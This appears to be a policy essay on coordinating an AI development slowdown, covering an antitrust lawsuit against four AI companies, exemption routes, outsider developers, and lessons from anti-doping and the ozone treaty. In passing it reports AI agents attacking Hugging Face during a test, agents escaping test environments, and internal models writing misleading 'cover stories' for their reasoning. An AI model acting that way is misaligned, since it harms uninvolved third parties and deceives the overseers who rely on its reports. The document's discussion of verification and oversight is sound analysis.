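### Buist v. Anthropic

The question reached a court within a week of Amodei's September essay. On 18 September, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in federal court in California. They want to represent a nationwide class of paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and they seek an injunction and treble damages (three times the loss they can prove).

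The plaintiffs accept that AI may need to slow down but call the companies' plan a "shortcut" that "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability", as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports. They also don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". This argument closely follows the Supreme Court's reasoning about the engineers.

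Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint contains no internal documents or confidential witnesses and relies on executives' public statements and press reports. The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need an antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one, and the next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. According to the complaint, the request for a waiver proves that the companies knew they were coordinating, and going ahead without one proves intent.

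The plaintiffs' case looks difficult to win. Executives can praise the same idea without agreeing to carry it out, and the replies to Amodei set no speed, date or duration. The plaintiffs must also show that they lost something even though the companies kept releasing better models. But even a weak case can discourage cooperation, because the request for legal permission became evidence against the companies that wanted it. Lawyers who read the complaint may advise their clients to say less in public, and there would then be less open discussion of a limit.

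The amounts at stake could also be large in a stronger case. If a proven slowdown cost 20 million subscribers $2 a month each for a year, the loss would be $480 million, and treble damages would be $1.44 billion. The plaintiffs could collect the whole sum from any one of the companies. A 3% fine on a company with a turnover of $50 billion would be about the same amount, so a developer could risk as much money by following an unlawful limit as it would by violating a lawful one.

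The court has mostly dealt with procedure so far. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoke arbitration. *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs opposed this on 27 October. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026), published on 16 November, reports that the judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate. That decision doesn't settle whether the companies made an agreement or whether such an agreement would be illegal.

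By contrast, nonprofits sued the same four companies and Meta in a California state court on 12 November to freeze the development of advanced AI that can escape human control, as Atkins (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*. A court order to stop would solve the antitrust problem, since the companies would be following a judge's order rather than an agreement with one another. But the problem could return if the five defendants privately agreed to settle the case by slowing down.

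### The request for an exemption

In his essay, Amodei requested a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", which would not cover a joint decision to delay a model. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by 7 October AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

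The administration has responded coolly to the request but has not ruled out cooperation. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said he was suspicious of it, though he was giving a personal opinion, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Two days later Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered a meeting to any frontier company with a concern and said none had yet requested one. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* adds that his department was considering updating its guidance on sharing information about cyberattacks. The proposal also met resistance in Congress, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

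Altman and Lehane see no need for an exemption, and Lehane compared the work to airlines helping one another with safety. Some prominent antitrust officials from the Biden administration partly agree. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division, said that legitimate collaboration on safety and security needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it.

Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* discusses a 2014 statement in which the Justice Department and the FTC accepted the sharing of technical information about cyber threats. On the same basis, developers could probably share a method for detecting stolen model weights, or a warning that agents had learned to escape a certain kind of test environment. The statement doesn't settle whether they may coordinate release dates, capabilities or the pace of development. Altman is therefore probably right about shared incident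 reports and common tests, but companies relying on his view would have little protection if they agreed on a waiting period or compute cap.

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether competitors who agree to slow down for safety need special protection. Most of the answers, published in its *AI & Antitrust* (2026), opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. One contributor suggested that a standard-setting organization could handle safety within existing law. Another thought major developers had already shown that their incentives don't lead them to protect the public, and preferred regulation in advance.

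The contributor who gave the sharpest answer criticised the idea that existing law can simply weigh safety against lost competition. They thought the engineers' case arguably forbids such weighing, and that antitrust agencies lack the expertise for it. They also argued that if the agencies accepted safety as a reason to suppress competition, other industries would cite their own social goals to justify doing the same. This is a strong argument against leaving the decision to antitrust judges, but a much weaker one against a law on AI, since legislators weigh safety against competition all the time.

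### Five lawful routes

Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies have more room for collective safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests, because several existing routes offer some protection. To support a shared restriction, a route must also allow enforcement. The table gives a rough guide for the United States.

| Route | Common limit on pace | Shared inspection | Joint penalty for a breach | Protection from private antitrust suits |
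|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government mandate | Yes | Yes, under the law | Yes, imposed by the government | Strong |
| Statutory exemption | If the text covers it | If the text covers it | If the text covers it | Strong within the text |
| Agency letter or guidance | Doubtful | Probably, with limits on secrets | Doubtful | Weak |
| Standards body | Doubtful | Yes, through common tests and accredited auditors | Loss of a certificate | Partial |
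| Parallel unilateral action | No, each company sets its own | Each company can publish its evaluator's findings | No | Good if decisions are truly independent |

A mandate is the safest option legally. Felstead points out that obeying a binding law is plainly not a conspiracy, but sees no sign that Congress will pass one soon. Companies may lobby together for a mandate, even if it would reduce competition, because American courts protect joint petitions to the government. Informal encouragement from officials protects companies much less. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and approved of their scheme to support prices, and the Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity. A slowdown that the White House merely mediated would have the same problem.

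An antitrust exemption would let the companies run the limit themselves, and Congress has already passed a few that come close to covering such an agreement. The Defense Production Act protects companies that carry out voluntary agreements sponsored by the government for national defence, and it was used in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. To use it here, officials would have to decide that slowing AI serves national defence, which seems unlikely under this administration. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers only partial protection, as Holland & Knight note. It guarantees that joint research is judged under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss, but it generally doesn't protect an agreement that restricts the members' other research. A jointly run safety laboratory would therefore fit the Act much better than a promise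 to stop training models.

In a business review letter, the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan they have described. The letter doesn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, although Mondaq observes that courts may find such guidance persuasive. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reports that the department and the FTC are rewriting their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000. Felstead hopes the new version will describe when a pause could be judged under the rule of reason. A description like that would reassure companies about federal enforcement but wouldn't have prevented the Buist lawsuit.

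A standards body can write tests and accredit auditors, but it risks antitrust liability when its members use a standard against competitors. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit packed a fire safety association's meeting with new members to vote down rival plastic conduit. The Supreme Court refused to treat the vote as lobbying protected from antitrust law. An AI standards body would need open membership and published criteria, especially if customers wouldn't buy a model without its certificate. FINRA can punish its members with less legal risk because a federal agency supervises it, but the companies' planned authority would have no such supervision.

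Courts allow competitors to act alike, even while watching one another, if each decides independently. But a company can easily undermine that independence. In June, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. A conditional promise like this can help sustain a shared limit, but to an antitrust plaintiff it looks like an invitation to agree.

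A developer can still make its own limit partly enforceable by writing it into the safety framework that California law requires it to follow and letting an outside evaluator report whether it complies. Each rival could independently do the same, but without a law or an exemption, they would take a legal risk by promising one another to keep the limit.

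## Developers and countries outside the agreement

Nobody can punish a developer for breaking an agreement it never joined. An outsider benefits from the members' restraint just as a secret cheat would, but doesn't have to hide. The members fall behind it, and each will leave the agreement if it falls too far behind.

Suppose six developers follow a shared limit but differ in how many outsiders they will tolerate. The first stays only if there are no outsiders, the second tolerates one, the third two, and so on up to five. A seventh company then launches a frontier model without joining. The first developer leaves, which makes two outsiders, so the second leaves too, and the rest follow in turn. If the first had tolerated one outsider, all six would have stayed.

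A developer outside the agreement may be another American company. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), while Anthropic was postponing its next pretraining run. Some outsiders also object on principle. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, complained that a handful of powerful companies from one country would set the pace for everyone, according to The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*.

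### Why most athletes stay inside the Code

Sports bodies keep athletes under anti-doping rules by controlling a prize that athletes can't win anywhere else. The Olympic movement requires international federations and national committees to adopt the World Anti-Doping Code, so a sprinter who wants an Olympic medal has to accept testing. The Code has less influence where athletes can get rich without the Olympics. North America's big professional leagues never signed it and negotiate their drug rules with players' unions. A major league baseball player is suspended for 80 games, about half a season, after a first positive steroid test, while the Code's usual ban is four years.

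The Enhanced Games are a sports contest without a ban on doping. The New Atlantis' *Where’s the Thrill in the Enhanced Games?* lists the investors Peter Thiel, Christian Angermayer and Balaji Srinivasan among the backers. The organisers set the first Games, in swimming, track and weightlifting, for May 2026 in Las Vegas. They offered $250,000 for a win, compared with about $20,000 for a world title in swimming, and bonuses of up to $1 million for a world record.

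Ben Proud, a British swimmer who won silver at the 2024 Olympics, signed up in September 2025. So did the American sprinter Fred Kerley, a former world champion who was then suspended over missed drug tests. The Australian swimmer James Magnussen came out of retirement to join. All three had less to lose than a 20-year-old with two or three Olympics ahead of her, so their decisions are weak evidence that the ban is becoming less effective at deterring athletes in their prime.

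In June 2025, World Aquatics, the international swimming federation, increased the penalty for leaving by adopting a rule that lets it exclude anyone who takes part in such an event. The Enhanced Games sued the federation and others for up to $800 million under antitrust law, and a federal judge dismissed the suit that November.

World Aquatics also decides which swimming records count. Before the Games, the organisers announced that the swimmer Kristian Gkolomeev, who was taking banned drugs, had beaten the 50-metre freestyle record by 0.02 seconds. The federation rejected the claim. Refusing recognition works in swimming because swimmers mostly want the title, but an AI developer that ignores a limit gets a better model whether or not its rivals recognise the achievement.

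### How the ozone treaty drew countries in

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Every country eventually joined. A country that stayed out could have sold CFCs to the former customers of factories that closed in member countries, while still benefiting from a healthier ozone layer, which protects everyone.

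To reassure early joiners, the Montreal Protocol took effect only after at least 11 countries that together consumed two-thirds of the world's CFCs had ratified it. This meant no country had to give up CFCs while most of the market stayed outside. An AI limit could likewise start only when developers with, say, two-thirds of all frontier training compute had signed.

Trade rules then put pressure on the countries that hadn't joined. Within a year, members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members. Later they also had to stop selling CFCs to them and importing products that contained CFCs from them. If a refrigerator maker in a non-member country sells equally in 100 countries, it loses a tenth of its market when ten of them are members and nine-tenths when 90 are. Each new member made staying outside more expensive for the rest, which is the reverse of the collapse of the six developers. Non-members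 that could show they met the limits were exempt from the trade ban.

The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply with its limits on ozone-depleting chemicals, but China and India still stayed out because switching would cost them money and richer countries had caused most of the damage. In 1990 the members agreed to set up a fund, paid for by richer countries, to cover the extra cost. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since committed more than $4 billion.

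The Montreal Protocol had a large advantage that an AI agreement would lack. Chemical companies such as DuPont could develop substitutes for CFCs and expected to sell them. Nobody has a substitute that gives its owner the benefits of a more capable AI model without the danger.

### The foam factories in eastern China

By 2010 the Montreal Protocol had ended almost all legal production of CFC-11, a gas that factories used to make insulating foam. Old foam still leaked the gas, but scientists expected emissions to fall steadily. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that annual emissions had instead risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly 25%, after 2012, probably because someone was making the gas again.

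Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan sample air that has passed over eastern China. Matthew Rigby and colleagues combined the readings with weather models to work out where CFC-11 was coming from. In 2019 they traced an increase in emissions of about 7,000 tonnes a year to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This explained 40–60% of the global rise. The monitoring network had too few stations elsewhere to locate the rest. Investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternative.

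The Chinese government inspected foam makers and closed illegal producers. By 2019 emissions from eastern China were back to about their level before the rise, and global emissions were about 18,000 tonnes lower than in 2018.

China was a member of the treaty throughout, so a government's signature didn't guarantee that every factory would comply. The response was effective but slow, with about five years between the start of the rise in emissions and the first published evidence of it. That delay was tolerable because the ozone layer recovers over decades, but it would be too long for AI developers who are months apart. A training run also leaves no trace that a neighbouring country could detect by sampling the air.

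### How far behind the outsiders are

Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average, according to the research organisation Epoch AI, cited in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (December 2026). 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half months, based on dozens of tests. Most leading Chinese companies let anyone download their best models, so these figures are also a fair estimate of how far open-weight models trail the frontier.

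Epoch AI dates models by public release, which probably understates the American lead, because American companies often use their best models internally for months while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk would add about two months to the lead to account for this. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead.

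The leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the leading Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. From past trends, IFP estimates that this should put American models about 13 months ahead. The actual lead is smaller, and IFP attributes much of the difference to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one. It estimates that distillation has gained Chinese developers about 6.5 months. ChinaTalk calls the evidence scarce, and other estimates vary quite a lot.

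### How long a lead would last

Suppose a developer with a six-month lead accepts a waiting period of two to three months per model generation, close to the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants in law, while a follower ignores the wait and otherwise works equally fast. If each generation delays the leader by the full wait, the lead is gone after two generations with a three-month wait (6/3) or three generations with a two-month wait (6/2).

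That is close to the worst case, because the leader can continue its research with older models during the wait. If the new model makes research r times as fast, the work done during a wait of w days would have taken only w/r days with it. The number of days each generation costs the leader is therefore

w(1 − 1/r).

The table divides a lead of 180 days by this loss. Its calendar times again assume a successor that needs 120 days of research with existing tools. They leave out training runs, which would make them longer.

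| Speed-up from the new model | Lead gone with a 60-day wait | Lead gone with a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | After 18 generations, 5.4 years | After 12 generations, 3.8 years |
| 2 times | After 6 generations, 18 months | After 4 generations, 14 months |
| 10 times | After 3.3 generations, 7 months | After 2.2 generations, 7 months |

The lead disappears fastest once AI does most of the research, which is also when a waiting period would improve safety the most. On these figures, American rivals are a more urgent problem than Chinese ones. A company with a three-month lead over a domestic competitor outside the agreement would lose it in half the time, which is a strong argument for a law that binds every American developer.

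Several things would change the result, most importantly that followers learn from the leader. ChinaTalk compares them to cyclists saving energy in another rider's slipstream. If the leader's next model arrives three months late, followers also wait longer for a better model to copy. If this slows them by half as much as the leader, a three-month delay shortens the leader's lead by only a month and a half, and the lead lasts four generations instead of two. The half is a guess, since recovering half of a gap by copying doesn't mean that half of all progress comes from copying. Followers would also find progress harder as they caught up, because they would have less left to copy.

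An outsider can also get around the limit by using the leader's models. Suppose the leader releases a new model to customers during the waiting period. The leader may not yet use that model for its own capability research, but a competitor with a subscription can. To prevent this, the leader would have to delay the release as well and lose some of its lead. Anthropic held its Mythos model back from February to June, and Amodei wrote in October that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, as quoted by Tech Trenches.

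ChinaTalk is more optimistic about longer delays before release, because Chinese developers would go without new American models for roughly as many months as the American companies held them back. This seems right if the companies can keep the models from leaking.

Better defences against distillation would lengthen the lead. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data collected through distillation by 90–99%. OpenAI says that its testers' success at extracting hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. If distillation stopped completely and IFP is right about how much it helps, the lead would grow towards 13 months, enough for about four generations at three months each. But Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its measures. Resellers in China already offer access to Claude through foreign accounts, and copiers can still see a coding model's actions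 when its reasoning is hidden.

A cap on compute has a different effect from a waiting period. If 16 times the compute, or four doublings, is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth 3.25 months. American companies that gave up half their compute would see a one-time loss of about 3.25 months from their lead. ChinaTalk concludes that limits of this kind would reduce the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it, so the country could regulate without waiting for China. The argument is fairly persuasive for a moderate limit. It is weaker if Chinese developers obtain many more chips, and it depends heavily on estimates of distillation that nobody has tested by slowing down.

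### Restraint at home and export controls abroad

Amodei wants to slow American developers while holding back Chinese ones. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) describes how his September essay asked Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling and against Chinese use of data centres abroad. He thought such measures could widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years. A wider lead gives the United States more time to work on safety. If export controls widened the lead from six months to twelve, and the United States lost three months of it per generation, the lead would last four generations instead of two.

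China's commerce ministry responded to Amodei's plan by invoking the Cold War. Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026) reports a more specific objection from Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, who said Amodei admits that slowing AI worldwide will require China's cooperation but openly seeks to widen the American lead over China. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* quotes China Daily comparing the plan to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

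The conflict these critics describe is real, even though they speak for a government that wants the chips. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count trying to slow a competitor as one of the two main things a country does in a race. Beijing could therefore reasonably see the export controls as racing, even if American companies accept limits at home.

Amodei answers that neither side has to give up its security to accept a limit. His model is the missile treaties, which left each superpower with its deterrent, and he argues that slowing self-improvement from extremely fast to somewhat fast "gives up relatively little strategic advantage". In November he again called for coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". He thinks democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, so he regards the democracies' lead as a condition of slowing down safely.

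The missile comparison only partly answers the objection. The superpowers that signed those treaties had roughly comparable arsenals, and neither had to accept that the other would stay ahead. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He proposes threatening trade restrictions to get an agreement that binds both sides. His proposal is closer to the Montreal Protocol, whose trade ban ended for a country once it joined or complied. Amodei's controls would stay in place even if China accepted a speed limit, so they give it no reason to accept one.

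The controls also have practical limits. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that Chinese companies can rent advanced American chips in Southeast Asia. Beijing can also retaliate by restricting rare earths, which are needed to make missiles and drones. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* describes an old disagreement over whether strict controls keep a rival behind or push it to develop technology that may eventually be better.

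### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

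In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue on AI between the United States and China had begun. He expected the two countries to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and, according to Bessent, agreed that AI should not take major military actions on its own. Bessent also said that the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included the military understanding.

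By early December, the dialogue had produced a way to report accidents and an unwritten understanding about weapons, but no limit on training or on AI's use in research. Trump had declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, had urged both governments to start discussing how to moderate the speed of development, without expecting a treaty. IFP recommends using the talks to write joint guidelines for rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare verification measures. Both are reasonable next steps because they don't require either side to slow down first.

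China has also proposed its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang announced in July 2025. The American defence think tank NIPP (2026) sees it as a rival to the British and American institutes that test frontier models. If countries build separate testing systems, a developer could satisfy one and remain outside another.

### What could bring outsiders in

Members can attract an outsider only with something it wants and can't easily get elsewhere. For Chinese developers, computing power comes closest to meeting both conditions. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", as quoted in CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*. Anthropic's policy executive Chhabra (2025) told senators that chips and chipmaking tools were the most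 significant factor the United States could control, although he was arguing for withholding them.

| Offer to an outsider | Can members withdraw it after a breach? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Access to chips | Only future deliveries | Delivered chips keep working |
| Access to cloud computing | Yes, within hours or days | Providers in other countries may not cooperate |
| Access to markets | Yes, but slowly | Open-weight models need no seller; risk of retaliation |
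| Shared safety results | No | Most useful to the public if outsiders get them anyway |

Cloud computing looks like the best reward because members can cut off access after a breach. A Chinese developer could rent American chips for as long as evaluators confirmed that it was staying within the limit. But Washington would be supplying computing power to a competitor, and Beijing might not want its companies to depend on a service that a foreign government could end. NDTV reports that China has already avoided buying Nvidia's H200 chips, which Washington was willing to sell, in order to develop its own industry. If that effort succeeds, both chips and cloud access will lose much of their value as rewards, so the offer is probably worth more now than in a few years.

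Members could allow only compliant developers to sell to their hospitals and banks. Access to these markets would matter to companies that need income. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. The restriction would work better on a paid service than on a model that customers can download and run themselves.

Safety results are a poor reward for joining the agreement, but they are still worth sharing with developers outside it. If one company finds a way to stop AI agents from escaping a test environment, everyone is safer when outsiders use it too, so withholding the method to punish them would increase the danger the agreement was meant to reduce.

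The ozone treaty gave poorer countries extra time, and an AI agreement could do something similar with a waiting period that covers only models that advance the frontier. A developer six months behind would be free to catch up and would have to slow down only once it did. The leader would still lose its lead, but to a company that then accepted the same limit. Beijing would have a better reason to sign such an agreement than one that kept its companies in second place. American developers would have to accept Chinese companies catching up, which neither Amodei nor the White House has so far offered.

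## How AI companies differ from athletes

Anti-doping agencies have to watch thousands of athletes in most of the world's countries, while a shared restriction on AI might bind six companies. That makes inspection much easier. METR has six people working inside Anthropic, and teams of that size at six companies would total 36 people. No sports body could afford a resident tester for every athlete. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) points to a better precedent for AI, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

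With so few members, though, an agreement has to work almost every time. If 5% of sprinters dope, a federation can reasonably call its testing a success. If each of six developers independently has a 5% chance of breaking a limit in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^6, or 26%, and one breach could be enough to make the others leave. To lower that chance to 1%, each developer's chance of cheating would have to be about 0.17%.

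The number of developers is also small only if we count just the companies that can afford the largest training runs. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier research. He cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations in two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. Nobody can find every cluster that small, although proving that an idea works at full scale takes far more computing. Having few companies to inspect very probably makes compliance with a compute cap or a waiting period easier to check than doping, but it helps much less with a limit on research.

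### Employees as witnesses

An AI company controls most of the records an inspector would want, whereas an athlete can't alter the evidence in her blood. But a company can't secretly train a frontier model without involving its staff, while an athlete can dope alone. Baker and colleagues list the people who would know about a false declaration, including the engineers doing the work, the managers who ordered it, and anyone the company assigned to fool the inspectors.

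Some people working on a secret AI project have a motive to reveal it that a doping cyclist's teammates lack, because the teammates don't expect his drugs to kill them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, suggests that people on such a project may be afraid of what they are building.

AI employees spoke out often in 2026. In February, Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its interest in advertising, and Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned with a letter saying "The world is in peril", according to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*. In September, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* adds that Mikita Balesni, then at OpenAI, posted that AI was more than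 10% likely to kill all humans. These statements are good evidence that staff will criticise their employers in public, but weaker evidence that they would expose a breach, because the statements were about danger and priorities and didn't reveal that a company had broken a specific rule.

OpenAI fired Balesni and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Its security team had asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their messages, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. All three deny breaking any rules. Korbak, who had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigation, wrote that "talking to METR was my job," as quoted in The Indian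 Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

OpenAI replied on 9 October that it had found a breach of trust beyond what the three fired safety researchers had described, and that it does not fire people for raising concerns. The statement, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, contains no evidence for the breach, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Either way, other employees don't know exactly which contacts with outside investigators are forbidden.

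Some people kept speaking out after the firings. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published on 24 November, drew on more than two dozen sources who described internal debates at the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed that the most powerful unreleased models could be sold safely. Anonymous accounts like these could prompt an inspection but would seldom prove a breach.

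A regime could get better evidence by paying whistleblowers. Scher recommends copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. On a fine of $1.5 billion, the reward would be $150 million to $450 million, more than most employees' stock is worth. Because such sums also tempt people to invent accusations, Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when investigators can confirm the claim independently. Scher also suggests having at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that no forbidden research is under way. A company hiding such research would then have to deceive more of its staff or persuade them to lie.

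Enforcement gets harder as AI takes over the work. In September, people still set OpenAI's research priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks that took its agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, according to Fortune (2026). If that share falls, fewer people will see a breach happen. Scher thinks automation could also help inspectors, because intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. But anyone can copy an AI system, and a copy is harder to find than a researcher. Mills's sources also say that the most advanced internal models sometimes write a misleading "cover story" in place of their real reasoning. For now, employees probably make a company easier to police than an athlete who dopes alone, but that advantage may not last many years.

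### Rank and usefulness

As Devine argues, sport exists mainly to test and rank athletes. If a drug makes every sprinter 2% faster, banning it adds about a fifth of a second to each 100-metre race but barely changes the order of finish, so spectators lose very little. AI is useful in itself, so even if every developer slows down equally, patients wait longer for medicines that a better model would have helped to find.

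The cost of waiting can be large. Suppose the yearly benefits of AI double every year, and a shared restriction delays progress by two months. For as long as that growth continues, the public gets only 2^(−2/12), or 89%, of the benefits it would otherwise have had. In a year when the benefits would have been worth $1 trillion, the delay costs about $110 billion. If a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of that catastrophe by more than 0.11 percentage points. These figures are illustrative, but they show how people who agree about the value of AI can still disagree about pacing if they have different views on how much a two-month delay would reduce the risk.

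Restraint may also delay protection against AI. Willison (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who calls the need for defensive systems the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly. Pachocki adds that this need must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

Restrictions on AI companies are harder to enforce when outsiders want what a breach produces, as they may. A cyclist who takes EPO doesn't improve anyone else's health. But if a company broke a waiting period and released a model that found new antibiotics, hospitals and patients would have good reason to ask the authority not to penalize it.

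The public loses something from a doping ban too, because sports fans enjoy world records. It would also lose less from a limit on AI than the total value of AI suggests. Many uses of AI are contests. If both sides in a lawsuit get better models, neither is more likely to win, so the public loses little when both have to wait. Customers could also keep using existing models while developers held back new ones. The public would still very likely lose more from a limit on AI than from a doping ban, and this difference almost certainly makes enforcement harder.

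### Who gets hurt

Chwang bases his case for a doping ban on harm to the athletes who dope. He deliberately leaves out children, families and the wider society, because he thinks sports organizations owe their first duty to athletes. AI accidents can hurt people who aren't competing. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which had no part in the test the agents were taking.

Harm to outsiders strengthens the case for giving a public authority real powers, but it also weakens a company's reasons for caution. An athlete who damages her heart bears most of the harm herself, while a company that expects to pay for 1% of an accident's damage will treat a $100 billion accident as a $1 billion one. This difference is smaller for a disaster that would also kill the company's executives.

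Having more potential victims may not lead to better enforcement. A clean athlete who finishes fourth behind a doper has lost a medal and has good reason to complain, while someone whom a future model might harm has lost nothing yet and couldn't show a court any damage. Public concern is broad. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* mentions a poll in which most Americans thought AI was developing too fast. But a worry that many people share can have less political influence than a loss that a few people feel strongly. The larger number of potential victims makes enforcement easier to justify, but it could either help or hinder enforcement in practice.

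### Advantages that outlast the breach

Muscle fibres are cells with many nuclei, which direct the production of new protein. Steroids and hard training can add nuclei, and the "muscle memory" theory holds that these remain after the muscle shrinks and help it grow back. *Skeletal Muscle Memory* (Traversa, 2024), a review by a WADA scientist, describes the main experiment. Researchers gave mice testosterone for 14 days, waited three months, and then forced a muscle to carry extra load. Its fibres grew by 31% in cross-section, compared with 6% in untreated mice. According to *Challenging the principle of "No presumption of advantage"*, the treated muscles had returned to about their original size within weeks of the treatment, so the mice had kept the ability to grow muscle rather than the added muscle itself.

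The evidence in people is limited. One study compared eight steroid users, seven former users and ten people who had never used steroids. *Skeletal muscle memory: implications for sports, aging and nutrition* reports that the former users had more nuclei than the non-users in one type of muscle fibre, but their fibres were no larger. Traversa notes that former users who kept training still lost muscle size. *Molecular Regulation of Skeletal Muscle Growth and Organelle Biosynthesis* cites human data suggesting that people who stop training lose the nuclei they gained from it. At least 120 athletes with past doping offences competed at the 2016 Olympics, and 31 of them won medals, but this doesn't establish whether past doping still helped them, because many were presumably exceptional athletes anyway.

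Even if the effect is real in people, an athlete can't give her muscles to a teammate, and her career eventually ends. An AI model with 200 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 400 gigabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can copy in just over five minutes. The model can also write code and training data for its successors.

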